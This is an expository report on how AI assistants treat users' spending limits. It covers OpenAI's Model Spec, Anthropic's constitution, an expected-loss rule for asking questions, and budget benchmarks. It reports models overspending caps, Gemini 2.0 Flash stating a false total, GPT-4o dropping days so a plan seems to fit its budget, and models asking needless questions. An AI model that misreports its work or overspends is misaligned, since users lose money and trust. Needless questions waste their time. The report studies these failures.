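OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that are relevant to the $152 room, though neither company's rules settle every version of the case. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 29, 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes the aim as understanding what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

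Taken alone, that could justify booking the $152 room. But the Spec also warns against going too far. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the changes, it criticises both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, may consider how the user would respond to information she has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. In the hotel case, GPT could tell her about the breakfast, but it could not treat its confidence that she would agree as her agreement.

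The guidance on the letter and spirit of instructions leads to the same result. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should follow both, consider other evidence of what the user wants, and check with her when it finds a new opportunity she might like, such as the better room at $152. GPT also should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, so it could not have another agent book the room.

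The Model Spec's new section on context covers memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. Its most directly relevant rule on limits, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, is that preferences GPT infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. If the user paid $170 on each of her last three trips, GPT may infer that she can afford $152, but it must still follow her instruction to spend "at most $150". GPT also should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user asks it to, so a $150 cap for one cheap weekend should not limit her next business trip.

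These rules come close to forbidding the purchase when the wording is "at most $150". They are less clear when she writes only "$150", because GPT must first decide whether that is an explicit limit or a rough target. Cornelißen reports that when something is unclear or an action is costly, GPT should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently. An assistant that books at $152 and adds "I assumed $2 over was fine" has disclosed its assumption, but it hasn't given the user the choice she would have had if it had asked first.

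An older version of the Model Spec, published in October 2025, may have left room for the flexible view, because under it an instruction does not apply if the assistant suspects it is mistaken (OpenAI, 2025). This makes sense for a slip, as when a user asks for a hotel in central London at "$15 a night" and has probably left out a zero. But it is hard to call a clear $150 cap mistaken because the user might have chosen another number with better information. Even with the slip, asking is safer than assuming $150, and the 2025 version recommends clarifying questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user intends.

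OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. However, other companies build assistants on OpenAI's models, and the 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. Mowshowitz finds this order fundamentally unchanged in the new version. A hotel chain could therefore tell its assistant to mention an upgrade after every search. Buying the upgrade would clearly conflict with a guest's price cap, but it is less clear that mentioning it would.

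OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so its rules can't show how often GPT makes purchases without approval.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. It distinguishes a person's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and the unstated background standards the person expects an answer to meet. In the hotel request, the user's immediate desire is a room for $150 or less, and her final goal may be to catch an early train after a good night's sleep. One background standard is probably that the assistant won't spend money she hasn't agreed to spend.

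The constitution also warns Claude against reading requests too literally or too liberally. Not mentioning the $152 room could be too literal, given how much better it is. Booking a $190 suite so she sleeps well would be too liberal. Booking the $152 room is harder to classify, because it serves her final goal at a trivial extra cost but exceeds the one number she gave.

Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, which favours leaving this choice to her. But the constitution presents these as considerations to balance, with no fixed order between a user's deeper goal and a limit she has stated. Anthropic gives the constitution final authority, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with its letter and its spirit. A more specific rule about purchases would have to fit this general account of helpfulness.

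Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI's approach has an advantage for spending limits because a user can predict what an assistant will do if inferred preferences never override explicit instructions. Claude's judgement might serve her better when she is on a plane and the last room costs $152, but she can be less sure what it will do on an ordinary day.

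### Do the examples help with the hard cases?

Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several separate reasons lead to the same answer. Neither a reader nor a model can learn from such an example which reason would be enough alone. He argues that these examples fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

One of Cornelißen's examples has this weakness when applied to spending limits. An agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill change. Changed details are a common sign of fraud, the money may be hard to recover, and the user may never have approved payments to the new account. Any of these reasons would justify asking. A model could learn from the example to be careful about fraud and still book the $152 room, because nothing about that booking suggests fraud.

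A more useful example would leave the user's authority as the only reason not to book. The hotel would be reputable, the booking would be refundable, and GPT would have excellent evidence that the user would like the room, but the price would be $2 over the "at most $150" she wrote. According to OpenAI's account of the Spec, its examples often use hard prompts near an important decision boundary, and this case is much nearer to one than the example with the changed bank details.

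The criticism therefore applies to this question, but it is a limited problem because the general rule on inferred preferences already settles the case of "at most $150". Examples would help more in cases the rule doesn't settle. OpenAI could show how an assistant should treat a $152 room when the user asks for "$150 at most", "around $150", or just "$150".

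## When should an assistant ask, and when should it decide for itself?

A user who writes only "$150" could mean a limit or a rough target. The assistant can ask her, but every question takes her time, and an assistant that asks about every condition saves her little work. Whether to ask depends on how unsure the assistant is and how bad each wrong guess would be for her.

### The expected-loss rule

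A simple rule needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the condition is a hard constraint, which the assistant estimates from the wording and the circumstances.
- L is the user's loss if the assistant breaks a real limit.
- M is her loss if the assistant rejects a better option because of a mere wish.
- c is the cost of asking, including her time and any delay.

L, M and c have to be in the same unit, such as dollars or points of annoyance.

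Suppose the condition is a hard limit with probability p and a wish otherwise. Treating a wish as a limit causes a loss of M, so the expected loss from treating the condition as hard is (1 − p)M. Treating a limit as a wish causes a loss of L, so the expected loss from treating the condition as soft is pL. Asking causes a loss of c in either case.

Suppose first that the assistant can't ask. It should treat the condition as hard when (1 − p)M is less than pL, which rearranges to:

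**p > p\*, where p\* = M / (L + M)**

If it can ask, a question is the best choice when c is less than both expected losses. That requires pL > c and (1 − p)M > c, or together:

**c/L < p < 1 − c/M**

The assistant should treat the condition as soft below this range and as hard above it. The expected loss from guessing is highest at p\*, where it is LM/(L + M) for either guess. If c is higher than this loss, the range is empty and the assistant should never ask.

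### An allergy and a colour

Suppose a user orders a cake and says something unclear about nuts. If she has an allergy, a cake with nuts could make her seriously ill, so L is 100. If she only mildly dislikes nuts, a cake without them is nearly as good as the best one in the shop, so M is 5. Another user asks for a blue suitcase. If he needs blue, he can return a grey one with some trouble, so L is 10. If he only prefers blue, considering only blue suitcases makes him miss a much better one, so M is 20. The inconvenience of a question is 2 in both cases.

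| | Nuts in a cake | Colour of a suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from breaking a real limit, L | 100 | 10 |
| Loss from obeying a mere wish, M | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of asking, c | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold p\* if the assistant can't ask | 4.8% | 66.7% |
| Treat as soft | p below 2% | p below 20% |
| Ask | p from 2% to 60% | p from 20% to 90% |
| Treat as hard | p above 60% | p above 90% |

If there is a 10% chance of an allergy, the expected loss is 4.5 for leaving out the nuts, 10 for including them, and 2 for asking, so the assistant should ask. If it can't reach the user, it should leave out the nuts, even though there is a 90% chance that she has no allergy.

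At an 80% chance of an allergy, the assistant should leave out the nuts without asking, because doing so has an expected loss of only 1. High stakes don't always justify a question, because the safe choice may have a small expected loss. If L were 10,000 instead of 100, the bottom of the asking range would fall from 2% to 0.02%, but the top would stay at 60%.

If there is a 50% chance that blue is a hard constraint for the suitcase, the expected loss is 10 for insisting on blue and 5 for ignoring the colour. Asking is again the best option, with an expected loss of 2, but if the assistant gets no answer, it should choose the better suitcase in another colour.

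The rule is a simple case of the *value of information*, a concept from decision theory that dates from the early 1960s. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the general version to AI agents. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much better it could act with the answer than without it, then subtracts c. It asks the question with the highest result, if that result is above zero. When a condition has only two possible readings, a reliable answer is worth the smaller of pL and (1 − p)M.

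People roughly follow a similar pattern. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks it has. The bartender could list everything, name only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. When the list was long, participants were more likely to ask if they didn't know the customer's taste, but when it was short, they tended to list everything.

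A second experiment used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Participants rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to ask a clarifying question, such as which cabinet. Ratings rose by about 20 points when there were two possible actions instead of one, but no further when there were three. They rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

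### The rule's assumptions

The calculation assumes that the user's answer is correct, but a host ordering for guests may not know about their allergies. Suppose the chance of an allergy is 50% and hosts' answers are wrong 5% of the time. After the host says "no allergy", the chance of an allergy is still 5%. That is above the 4.8% threshold, so the assistant should leave out the nuts whatever the host says and has no reason to ask.

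The rule also assumes that the condition is either a limit or a wish of known strength. But the user may want blue enough to pay $10 extra but not $50, in which case the assistant would do better to ask, "Is blue worth $30 more to you?" The numbers are hard to estimate, especially M, which depends on what is for sale. c may also rise with each question, since a fifth question in a row annoys people more than the first.

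Another assumption is that the assistant acts only once. If it puts a grey suitcase in the basket and the user can reply "no, blue" before paying, the loss from a wrong guess is far less than 10. Suppose it is 2, the same as for answering a question. Ignoring the colour then has an expected loss of 2p, which is less than 2 unless blue is certain to be a requirement, so showing her the basket is better than asking first. This works only if she notices that the suitcase is grey.

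*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this possibility into a system called REVOIR. The system uses a language model to simulate what the user might want and how she would answer a question or correct a mistake. It asks only when asking has a higher net value than acting at once. In one test with a small model, letting a simulated user correct wrong answers reduced both the number of questions REVOIR asked and its total number of questions and corrections. Both numbers rose for every other method in the comparison.

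Finally, the rule applies only when it's unclear what the user meant, so a small L doesn't permit an assistant to exceed a clear "at most $150".

### When the same option is best either way

Suppose the best suitcase in the shop is blue. The assistant would choose it whether blue is a requirement or a wish, so it doesn't need to ask, even if p is 50%. M, which measures how much better the best option is when the assistant ignores the condition, is zero here.

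An assistant can tell whether a condition changes the choice only after it has looked at the options, so it should usually search first and then ask only about the conditions that do. If it asks "Does it have to be blue?" before searching, it may waste the user's time on a question whose answer makes no difference.

### A benchmark for asking, relaxing and acting

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether models can recognise this case. In their tasks, a request may leave out part of someone's ranking of the options, or the *objective*, meaning the rule by which a group combines its members' rankings. Let Γ(r, f, C) be the set of acceptable options when the complete rankings are r, the objective is f and the hard constraints are C. The test is whether any option is acceptable in every case that the request leaves open:

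**R = ⋂ Γ(r, f, C), taken over all the open cases**

The symbol ⋂ means that R contains only the options that appear in all of these sets. The right response then follows:

- **Act** if R contains at least one option, and choose an option from it.
- **Ask about a preference** if part of a ranking is missing, every possible ranking has an acceptable option, and no option is acceptable under all of them.
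- **Ask about the objective** if the same is true of the possible objectives.
- **Relax** if no option meets the hard constraints. The model must propose the cheapest change that the task permits, and an option that becomes feasible as a result.

The four task settings are giving out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing a shared apartment, and *stable matching*. In stable matching, the model pairs up the members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

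Li and colleagues arrange the tasks in matched pairs. Both members of a pair have the same source of difficulty, such as a missing preference, but only one of them calls for a question or a relaxation. Three pairs form a group of six tasks. In one group, four residents are choosing among four apartments:

| Source of difficulty | Version where the model should act | Version where it should not act yet |
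|---|---|---|
| One resident's ranking | She hasn't said whether she prefers Apartment 3 or 1. Apartment 1 is best either way. | She hasn't said whether she prefers Apartment 1 or 2. Her answer decides which is best, so the model should ask her. |
| The household's objective | It is either the best total ranking or the most first choices. Apartment 4 wins on both. | It may also be to avoid a low ranking by anyone, and then Apartment 1 wins. The model should ask which objective applies. |
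| The limits | Rent up to 10,000 and a commute up to 18 minutes. Only Apartment 3 qualifies. | Rent up to 7,000 and a commute up to 18 minutes. Nothing qualifies, so the model should propose a relaxation. |

In the first row, the household wants the apartment whose lowest place on anyone's list is as high as possible. Two other residents rank Apartment 1 third, and each other apartment is last on someone's list, so Apartment 1 is the right choice whether the first resident ranks it second or third. Her answer matters if she might rank it last, below Apartment 2.

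In the second row, two of the three possible objectives favor Apartment 4. The model still shouldn't settle the matter by majority, because nobody in the household has agreed to choose an objective that way.

The main test has 4,320 prompts. Li and colleagues generated tasks with four, six or eight people, options or pairs, and used exact solvers to find the right responses. Half of the prompts call for action, and the other half are split equally three ways, between the two kinds of question and relaxation. A model that never acted could get half of the responses right but no pair of prompts right, so they report both figures.

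### Models asked when they could have acted

GPT-6-Astra, from OpenAI, chose the right kind of response in 92.57% of cases. It got both tasks right in 85.56% of pairs and all six right in 65% of groups. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where acting was already justified. It failed on 14% of those tasks, but on fewer than 1% of the tasks that called for a question or a relaxation.

In 131 of these 303 cases, the only issue was whether any option met the limits. In each case, one option did, but the model didn't act on it. In a real search, such an error could lead a user to give up a limit unnecessarily.

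Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made the same kind of mistake more often. It chose the right response in 87.25% of cases and got 76.39% of pairs right. Of its 551 errors, 468 were in cases where it should have acted. In one meeting task from a related comparison, a participant hadn't said whether he preferred the third or the fourth time slot. The second slot was among the best choices either way, but Claude still asked him to compare the third and fourth.

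Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro held back on 11.3% of the tasks in which it should have acted, less often than GPT-6-Astra or Claude. But it missed 5.5% of the cases that called for a question or a relaxation, more than either of them.

These results don't show that models always ask too much. Li and colleagues' prompts list asking and relaxing among the possible responses, which may encourage models to choose them. On more open tasks, other researchers find that models ask too little. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, ordinary reasoning agents asked very little, and generally asked even less at higher reasoning effort. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 people with programming experience worked on software tasks with several agents and often complained that GPT-5 asked too few questions.

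The benchmark is also stricter than the expected-loss rule. It has no p, L, M or c, so a model must ask whenever the open cases have no shared solution, even if the options are almost equally good. A sensible assistant would sometimes just pick one. Under both approaches, a question is useless when one option is best in every case, and GPT-6-Astra and Claude made most of their mistakes in such situations.

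The tasks also specify which constraints are hard, so they test only how a model handles those constraints, not whether it can tell them from preferences.

### Clearer instructions changed the decisions

Li and colleagues then gave three models the same 2,160 tasks with three sets of instructions. The first set, the original prompts, often left the form of the answer vague. The second required JSON, a text format with named fields, and described what each field must contain. For a relaxation, for example, the model had to give the changed limit and the option it would then choose. The third also required evidence, such as the best option under each possible ranking.

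| Model | Instructions | Right kind of response | Both members of a pair right | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | Original | 92.59% | 85.74% | 50.79% |
| | Explicit fields | 94.58% | 89.17% | 94.40% |
| | Fields and evidence | 97.59% | 95.19% | 97.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Original | 85.74% | 74.07% | 32.18% |
| | Explicit fields | 90.56% | 81.67% | 87.13% |
| | Fields and evidence | 94.21% | 88.70% | 91.81% |
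| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 92.08% | 84.35% | 50.83% |
| | Explicit fields | 95.79% | 91.57% | 95.79% |
| | Fields and evidence | 96.99% | 93.98% | 96.99% |

A response counts as fully correct if the model chooses the right kind of response and a fixed program accepts its content. The low scores under the original instructions partly reflect the format of the answers. In the main test, GPT-6-Astra recognised all 720 cases that called for a relaxation, but the program accepted none of its answers because the main "action" field was missing or empty in every one. Some answers gave the chosen option in a different field, and the original instructions hadn't consistently told the model which field to use. A person might have found those answers usable.

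Format can't explain the first two columns of scores, because they depend only on the decision. The instructions probably helped by making the models do more of the necessary work. A model that lists the best option under each possible ranking has already worked out most of what it needs to tell whether one option is best under all of them. Simply reminding the models that they could ask or relax a constraint produced only small further gains.

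With explicit fields, GPT-6-Astra's decision accuracy rose from 95.28% to 99.72% on missing preferences but fell from 91.39% to 89.72% on constraints. Accuracy on constraints rose to 93.33% when the prompt also asked for evidence. A designer could apply the idea by having a shopping assistant write down its best choice under each reading of a condition before it asks the user anything.

### Users check less after answering questions

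The cost c usually stands for the user's time, but questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds, an apartment or a smart lock. Each scenario listed three hard constraints. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Everyone received one correct answer and two that each broke a stated constraint.

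Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 76% of the correct answers unchanged, compared with 61%, which suggests that the questions made the answers suit them better. But they also accepted 52% of the answers that broke a constraint, compared with 39%.

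Participants were more likely to accept an answer that broke a hard constraint when the assistant had asked them about that part of the plan. In the smart lock scenario, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether the participant wanted to install it personally, then recommend a lock that fit this preference but took two weeks to arrive. Participants accepted 60% of answers with a breach in a part they had discussed, but only 43% of those with a breach elsewhere.

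Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the conversation itself or the more personal answer made people less careful. Participants also didn't have to live with the lock or the apartment, and people may check more carefully when they are spending their own money. Participants correctly named the breach in 30% of flawed answers, down from 38%, but that difference could be due to chance.

Even when the assistant asked no questions, participants said afterwards that they had noticed the specific breach in only half of the flawed answers. An assistant that acts first and relies on the user to correct it therefore risks leaving breaches uncorrected. The researchers suggest that after asking a question, an assistant should run extra checks on the part of its answer that the question covered.

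### Fewer and better questions

Assistants can often ask fewer questions with little loss in performance. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks and allowed each agent one to three questions. Compared with unlimited questions, the limit reduced the burden on users by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of their task scores. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%.

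The researchers' measure of burden adds a penalty for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. When two conversations had the same number of questions, people agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. One confusing question about a hotel's cancellation terms could therefore take a user more effort than two simple ones about breakfast and distance.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the user and the agent are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. If the agent searches more on one task instead of asking, that person is free to help with the others. An agent can also keep working while it waits for a reply. For example, an assistant planning a trip could ask about the hotel and compare flights in the meantime, so waiting for the answer would barely slow the planning.

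Training can improve the questions an assistant asks. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed some details from descriptions of photographs. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to question a simulated user and write its own description, rewarding it for each missing detail it recovered.

When allowed the same number of questions, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the missing details, compared with 27.7% before training. Both versions did about equally badly when they couldn't ask questions, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped users match a target image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

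The trained model was less good at stopping its questions at the right point. When the simulated tests let it choose how many questions to ask, it asked fewer than there were missing details and recovered less of the missing information. Its questions were also longer, by at least 20 words on average when the number of questions was fixed.

REVOIR gets a similar result without training. On household cooking tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat a model that always asked by about six points. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues haven't yet tested it with real users.

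The goal of training also affects whether an assistant's questions are useful. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues trained a model to rebuild a person's whole profile of film tastes, starting with broad questions about genre and moving on to details such as directors. That could help a service get to know a new customer, but for a single request it may produce unnecessary questions, because much of what the assistant learns won't change which film it recommends.

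Users also have to be able to answer the questions an assistant asks. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied incomplete reports of software faults and found that questions about things a user can observe were easier to answer than questions about a program's internal state. They trained a small model to ask questions that were both relevant and answerable. The model's questions led to as many successful repairs as GPT-5's, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. In the hotel case, few users could say how much weight they give breakfast on a scale from 0 to 1, but most could say whether they would skip it to save $30.

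## How often do assistants break stated limits, and why?

An assistant can understand "$150 a night at most" and still book a room for $165. It may add up prices wrongly, overlook a fee, or forget the limit during a long conversation. How often this happens depends on the task and on whether the assistant can look up prices. In tests from 2026, the best shopping agent stayed within the user's budget in 87% of tasks, while models that planned trips without tools did so less than half the time.

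### Travel budgets

When Xie and colleagues released TravelPlanner in 2024, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for only 0.6% of the requests. Later systems have done much better. ATLAS, by Choi and colleagues, reached 35% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) report a pass rate of 52.65% for a system built on Qwen3-8B, a small model that they trained for the task.

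Even the newer figure is a poor measure of overspending. A plan passes TravelPlanner only if it is complete and meets every hard constraint, including the budget, the length of the trip and the cities to visit. A plan that skips a city therefore counts as a failure, just as a plan that costs too much does.

*TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) scored separately whether plans stayed within budget. The benchmark has 1,150 requests for trips of two to seven days between ten Chinese cities, each with a total budget for the group. The table shows how often plans stayed within budget when the researchers simply asked each model for a plan. For comparison, they wrote two programs that build a trip by fixed rules.

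| Planner | Plans within budget |
|---|---|
| Program that always puts the budget first | 92.17% |
| Program that may go moderately over budget | 62.73% |
| GPT-4o | 38.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.10% |
| GPT-5-chat | 24.12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.34% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17.94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.01% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.80% |

The program with the best score treats the budget as a hard constraint and everything else as a soft preference. If a plan costs too much, the program gradually gives up the user's preferences until the total fits. As a result, its plans met the cuisine condition 57% of the time, compared with 90% for the program that could overspend. But its score of 92% shows that nearly all of the budgets were achievable.

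The models lacked information and tools that a real travel assistant would have. The prompts said the models had a complete database of the city's attractions, hotels and restaurants, but supplied no prices. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the lack of tools, which left the models unable to look up details or calculate exactly. The scores therefore reflect what a model can do unaided more than how much weight it gives a budget.

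Changing the prompt helped somewhat. GPT-4o mini rose from 17% to 32% when prompted to reason step by step, and to 37% when also prompted to criticise and revise its own plan. In further runs, DeepSeek reached 47% with the same kind of self-criticism, the highest figure for any model without tools.

Tools helped more. The researchers gave about 250 of the requests to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run programs, and 57% of its plans met the budget. The rate ranged from 81% on requests of medium difficulty to 28% on the hard ones, which combined three or four kinds of preference and often had a tight budget. Claude Code ran on a slightly newer model than the Claude in the table, so tools may not account for all the improvement.

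All seven models in the table are now out of date. The most recent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released several stronger models since. But newer models aren't necessarily better at keeping to a budget, since GPT-5-chat did so less often than the older GPT-4o.

### Shopping baskets

In *ComboShoppingBench* (August 2026), Li, Mao and colleagues tested stronger models and let them search for prices. In each of the 291 tasks, an agent has to choose several items that belong together, such as the parts of a computer or a takeaway meal for four. The agent can search a fixed copy of a catalogue of more than four million products, use a calculator, and choose from five or six coupons. The budget applies to the final payment, after coupons and including delivery.

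A budget failure on this benchmark is the agent's fault, because every budget could be met. Before writing each request, the researchers found a real basket that suited the task and worked out its lowest price with the coupons. If the request set a cap, the cap was at least 15% above that price. The agent didn't have to find the same basket, and a third of the fully successful answers had no item in common with it.

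The evaluation covered 11 models, each with extended reasoning ("thinking") switched on and off. The best of these 22 configurations, GPT-5.5 with thinking, passed every check in 61.2% of tasks. The table shows its results beside those of four others.

| Configuration | Budget met | Items fit the request | Best coupons | Clear answer | Everything passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 86.3% | 83.8% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 61.2% |
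| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking | 87.3% | 69.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 80.1% | 71.1% | 91.1% | 96.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no thinking | 61.9% | 64.9% | 39.2% | 93.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no thinking | 82.5% | 76.6% | 91.8% | 19.6% | 11.3% |

The last column is a poor measure of broken limits. GPT-5.5 with thinking failed 39% of the tasks but missed the budget in only 14%, so in a quarter of all tasks it met the budget and failed for some other reason. Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking scored only 11.3%, but most of its failures came from badly presented answers, and it kept to the budget more often than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

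Overall scores also fall because requests have many parts. The tasks had an average of nearly 11 requirements for the items alone, and models missed only about 5–7% of individual requirements. If a model meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it meets all ten in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of tasks. A shopper who lists ten conditions would then find at least one unmet about 40% of the time.

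The budget column also needs correcting, because only about a third of the requests set a cap. Another third gave a range, and the rest asked for a total "around" some amount. Across all configurations, agents kept to 85% of the caps and 87% of the ranges, but hit only 49% of the "around" targets. They spent too little in 36% of the "around" cases.

Li, Mao and colleagues asked 35 people for the lowest and highest payments they would accept, to decide what counts as "around" a stated amount. The typical answers were 17% below the amount and 13% above it, and the benchmark allows 15% either way. An agent that spends too little may buy lower quality than the user wanted, but it hasn't spent money the user wanted to keep. The better estimate of how often these agents broke a spending limit is therefore the 15% of caps they exceeded or otherwise failed to meet. That average includes several weak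 configurations.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models in this table too. Switching on thinking raised the share of budgets GPT-5.5 met by 24 percentage points, which suggests that how a company sets up its model can matter as much as which model it uses.

### Why a plan ends up over budget

Some models report a total that doesn't match their own figures. In one TravelEval case, the user had 3,000 yuan, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave its plan's total as 2,930. The items added up to 5,420, including 4,000 for flights. The answer format required the model itself to state whether the plan was within budget, so a user who trusted that statement could have missed the overspend.

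A plan can also look affordable because part of it is missing. GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step about a seven-day trip for 4,200 yuan, returned a plan that cost exactly 4,200 but left out days four to six. The same model did better when asked for the plan directly, producing all seven days for 4,130 yuan. In the first plan, the only hint of a problem in the price was that it matched the budget exactly.

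**Fees and discounts** make the total harder to calculate. ComboShoppingBench adds a delivery fee for each takeaway or local shop, unless the order from that shop is large enough for free delivery. An agent that saves 3 yuan by buying the drinks from a second shop may add a 5-yuan delivery fee. Applying coupons in a different sequence can also change the total, and the benchmark subtracts fixed amounts before percentages.

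One of the paper's examples shows how easily this can go wrong. The items cost 150 yuan, one coupon takes off 20, another takes off 10%, and delivery costs 5. Suppose the user's limit is 120, a figure the example doesn't include:

| Calculation | Total | Within 120? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: (150 − 20) × 0.9 + 5 | 122 | no |
| Delivery forgotten: (150 − 20) × 0.9 | 117 | yes |
| Percentage taken off first: 150 × 0.9 − 20 + 5 | 120 | yes |

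Either mistake makes an order that is over the limit seem to meet it. Hotel taxes can push a room over the limit in the same way. The study's failure analysis doesn't separate missed fees from other pricing errors, so it isn't clear how many of the broken budgets were due to missed fees.

A calculator prevents arithmetic errors only if the agent uses it. With thinking turned on, Qwen3.6-27B used the calculator about once per task, down from about four times, and made more calculation errors. The share of budgets it met fell from 75% to 63%. Li, Mao and colleagues suggest that the model relied too much on its own reasoning when it needed exact arithmetic. For most other models, thinking improved the results.

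**Choosing one item at a time** can exhaust the budget even when every sum is right. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who has $1,000 for a bed frame, mattress, desk, chair, floor lamp, air purifier and carpet. The user wants three candidates for each, then the best-rated combination within the budget. An agent that clicked through web pages picked items one after another until the total passed $1,000, then stopped. It had left some categories empty and passed over cheaper items that would have kept the whole set within budget.

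The mistake in such a case comes well before the money runs out. Suppose, with invented prices, that the cheapest versions of the seven items cost $180, $200, $110, $80, $40, $90 and $70, in the order above. That makes $770, so the request is feasible. The agent chooses a $320 bed frame, which is fine, and then a $380 mattress. It has spent $700 and seems to have a comfortable $300 left. But the five remaining items cost at least $390, so it can no longer finish. To avoid this, an agent needs to check each choice against what is still to come:

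**money spent + price of this item + lowest cost of everything still to buy ≤ budget**

With the $320 bed frame, the mattress could cost at most $290. The check keeps the set within budget but doesn't ensure the best ratings, since a cheaper bed frame might leave enough money for a far better desk. Three candidates in each of seven categories make only 2,187 combinations (3⁷), and a short program can compare them all. Jiang and colleagues had another agent write such a program from structured lists of products and prices.

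The comparison is a single illustration in a paper that argues for replacing clicks with structured functions, so it doesn't show how often agents shop this way. The danger is greater if the agent pays for each item as it goes. An agent that only fills a basket can put the $380 mattress back, but one that has already bought it can no longer fulfill a request that was feasible at the start.

Travel planners have the same problem when they plan one day at a time, because an expensive first day leaves too little for the last. Bui and colleagues think that long tasks add another difficulty, which they call *constraint drift*. As search results and notes pile up, the budget in the user's first message makes up less and less of the text the model is working from. They suggest that the model then gives the budget less weight and mainly tries to make the next step fit the previous one.

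Their own system divides a trip among several planners, one for each day, so that none has to read the others' notes. It scored 8.67 percentage points higher than a system that plans the days in sequence with the same model, training and tools. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the new system also has a separate program that rejects any booking that would exceed the budget. That program could have prevented overspending even if the model's attention never drifted.

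### Limits that come up in conversation

In the tests so far, the user states everything at once, but in ordinary conversation people mention the budget, then an allergy, then a film they liked, and ask for a decision ten minutes later. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when complete instructions are revealed piece by piece. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models tended to guess at a solution before they had all the information, then rely too heavily on that guess.

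The travel results show a similar decline. In Oh and colleagues' version of TravelPlanner, the user adds conditions during the conversation. Bui and colleagues' system passed 44% of the tasks with two turns and 37% of those with three.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark with a simulated user who reacts to what the model says, whereas Laban and colleagues fixed the user's messages in advance. Its 490 scenarios cover everyday matters such as travel, food, purchases and work. The simulated user reveals facts gradually, over about nine exchanges on average, and ends with a request that tests whether the model takes all those facts into account.

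Three of the five scenario types directly concern limits and wishes. In the first, the model must track several constraints as they change. In the second, it must satisfy constraints from different parts of the conversation at once, often while the user is drawn to an option that breaks one of them. In the third, a preference conflicts with a firm rule.

| Model | Tracking constraints | Constraints that collide | Preference against rule | All 490 scenarios |
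|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 55% | 48% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 61% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 54% | 55% | 53% |
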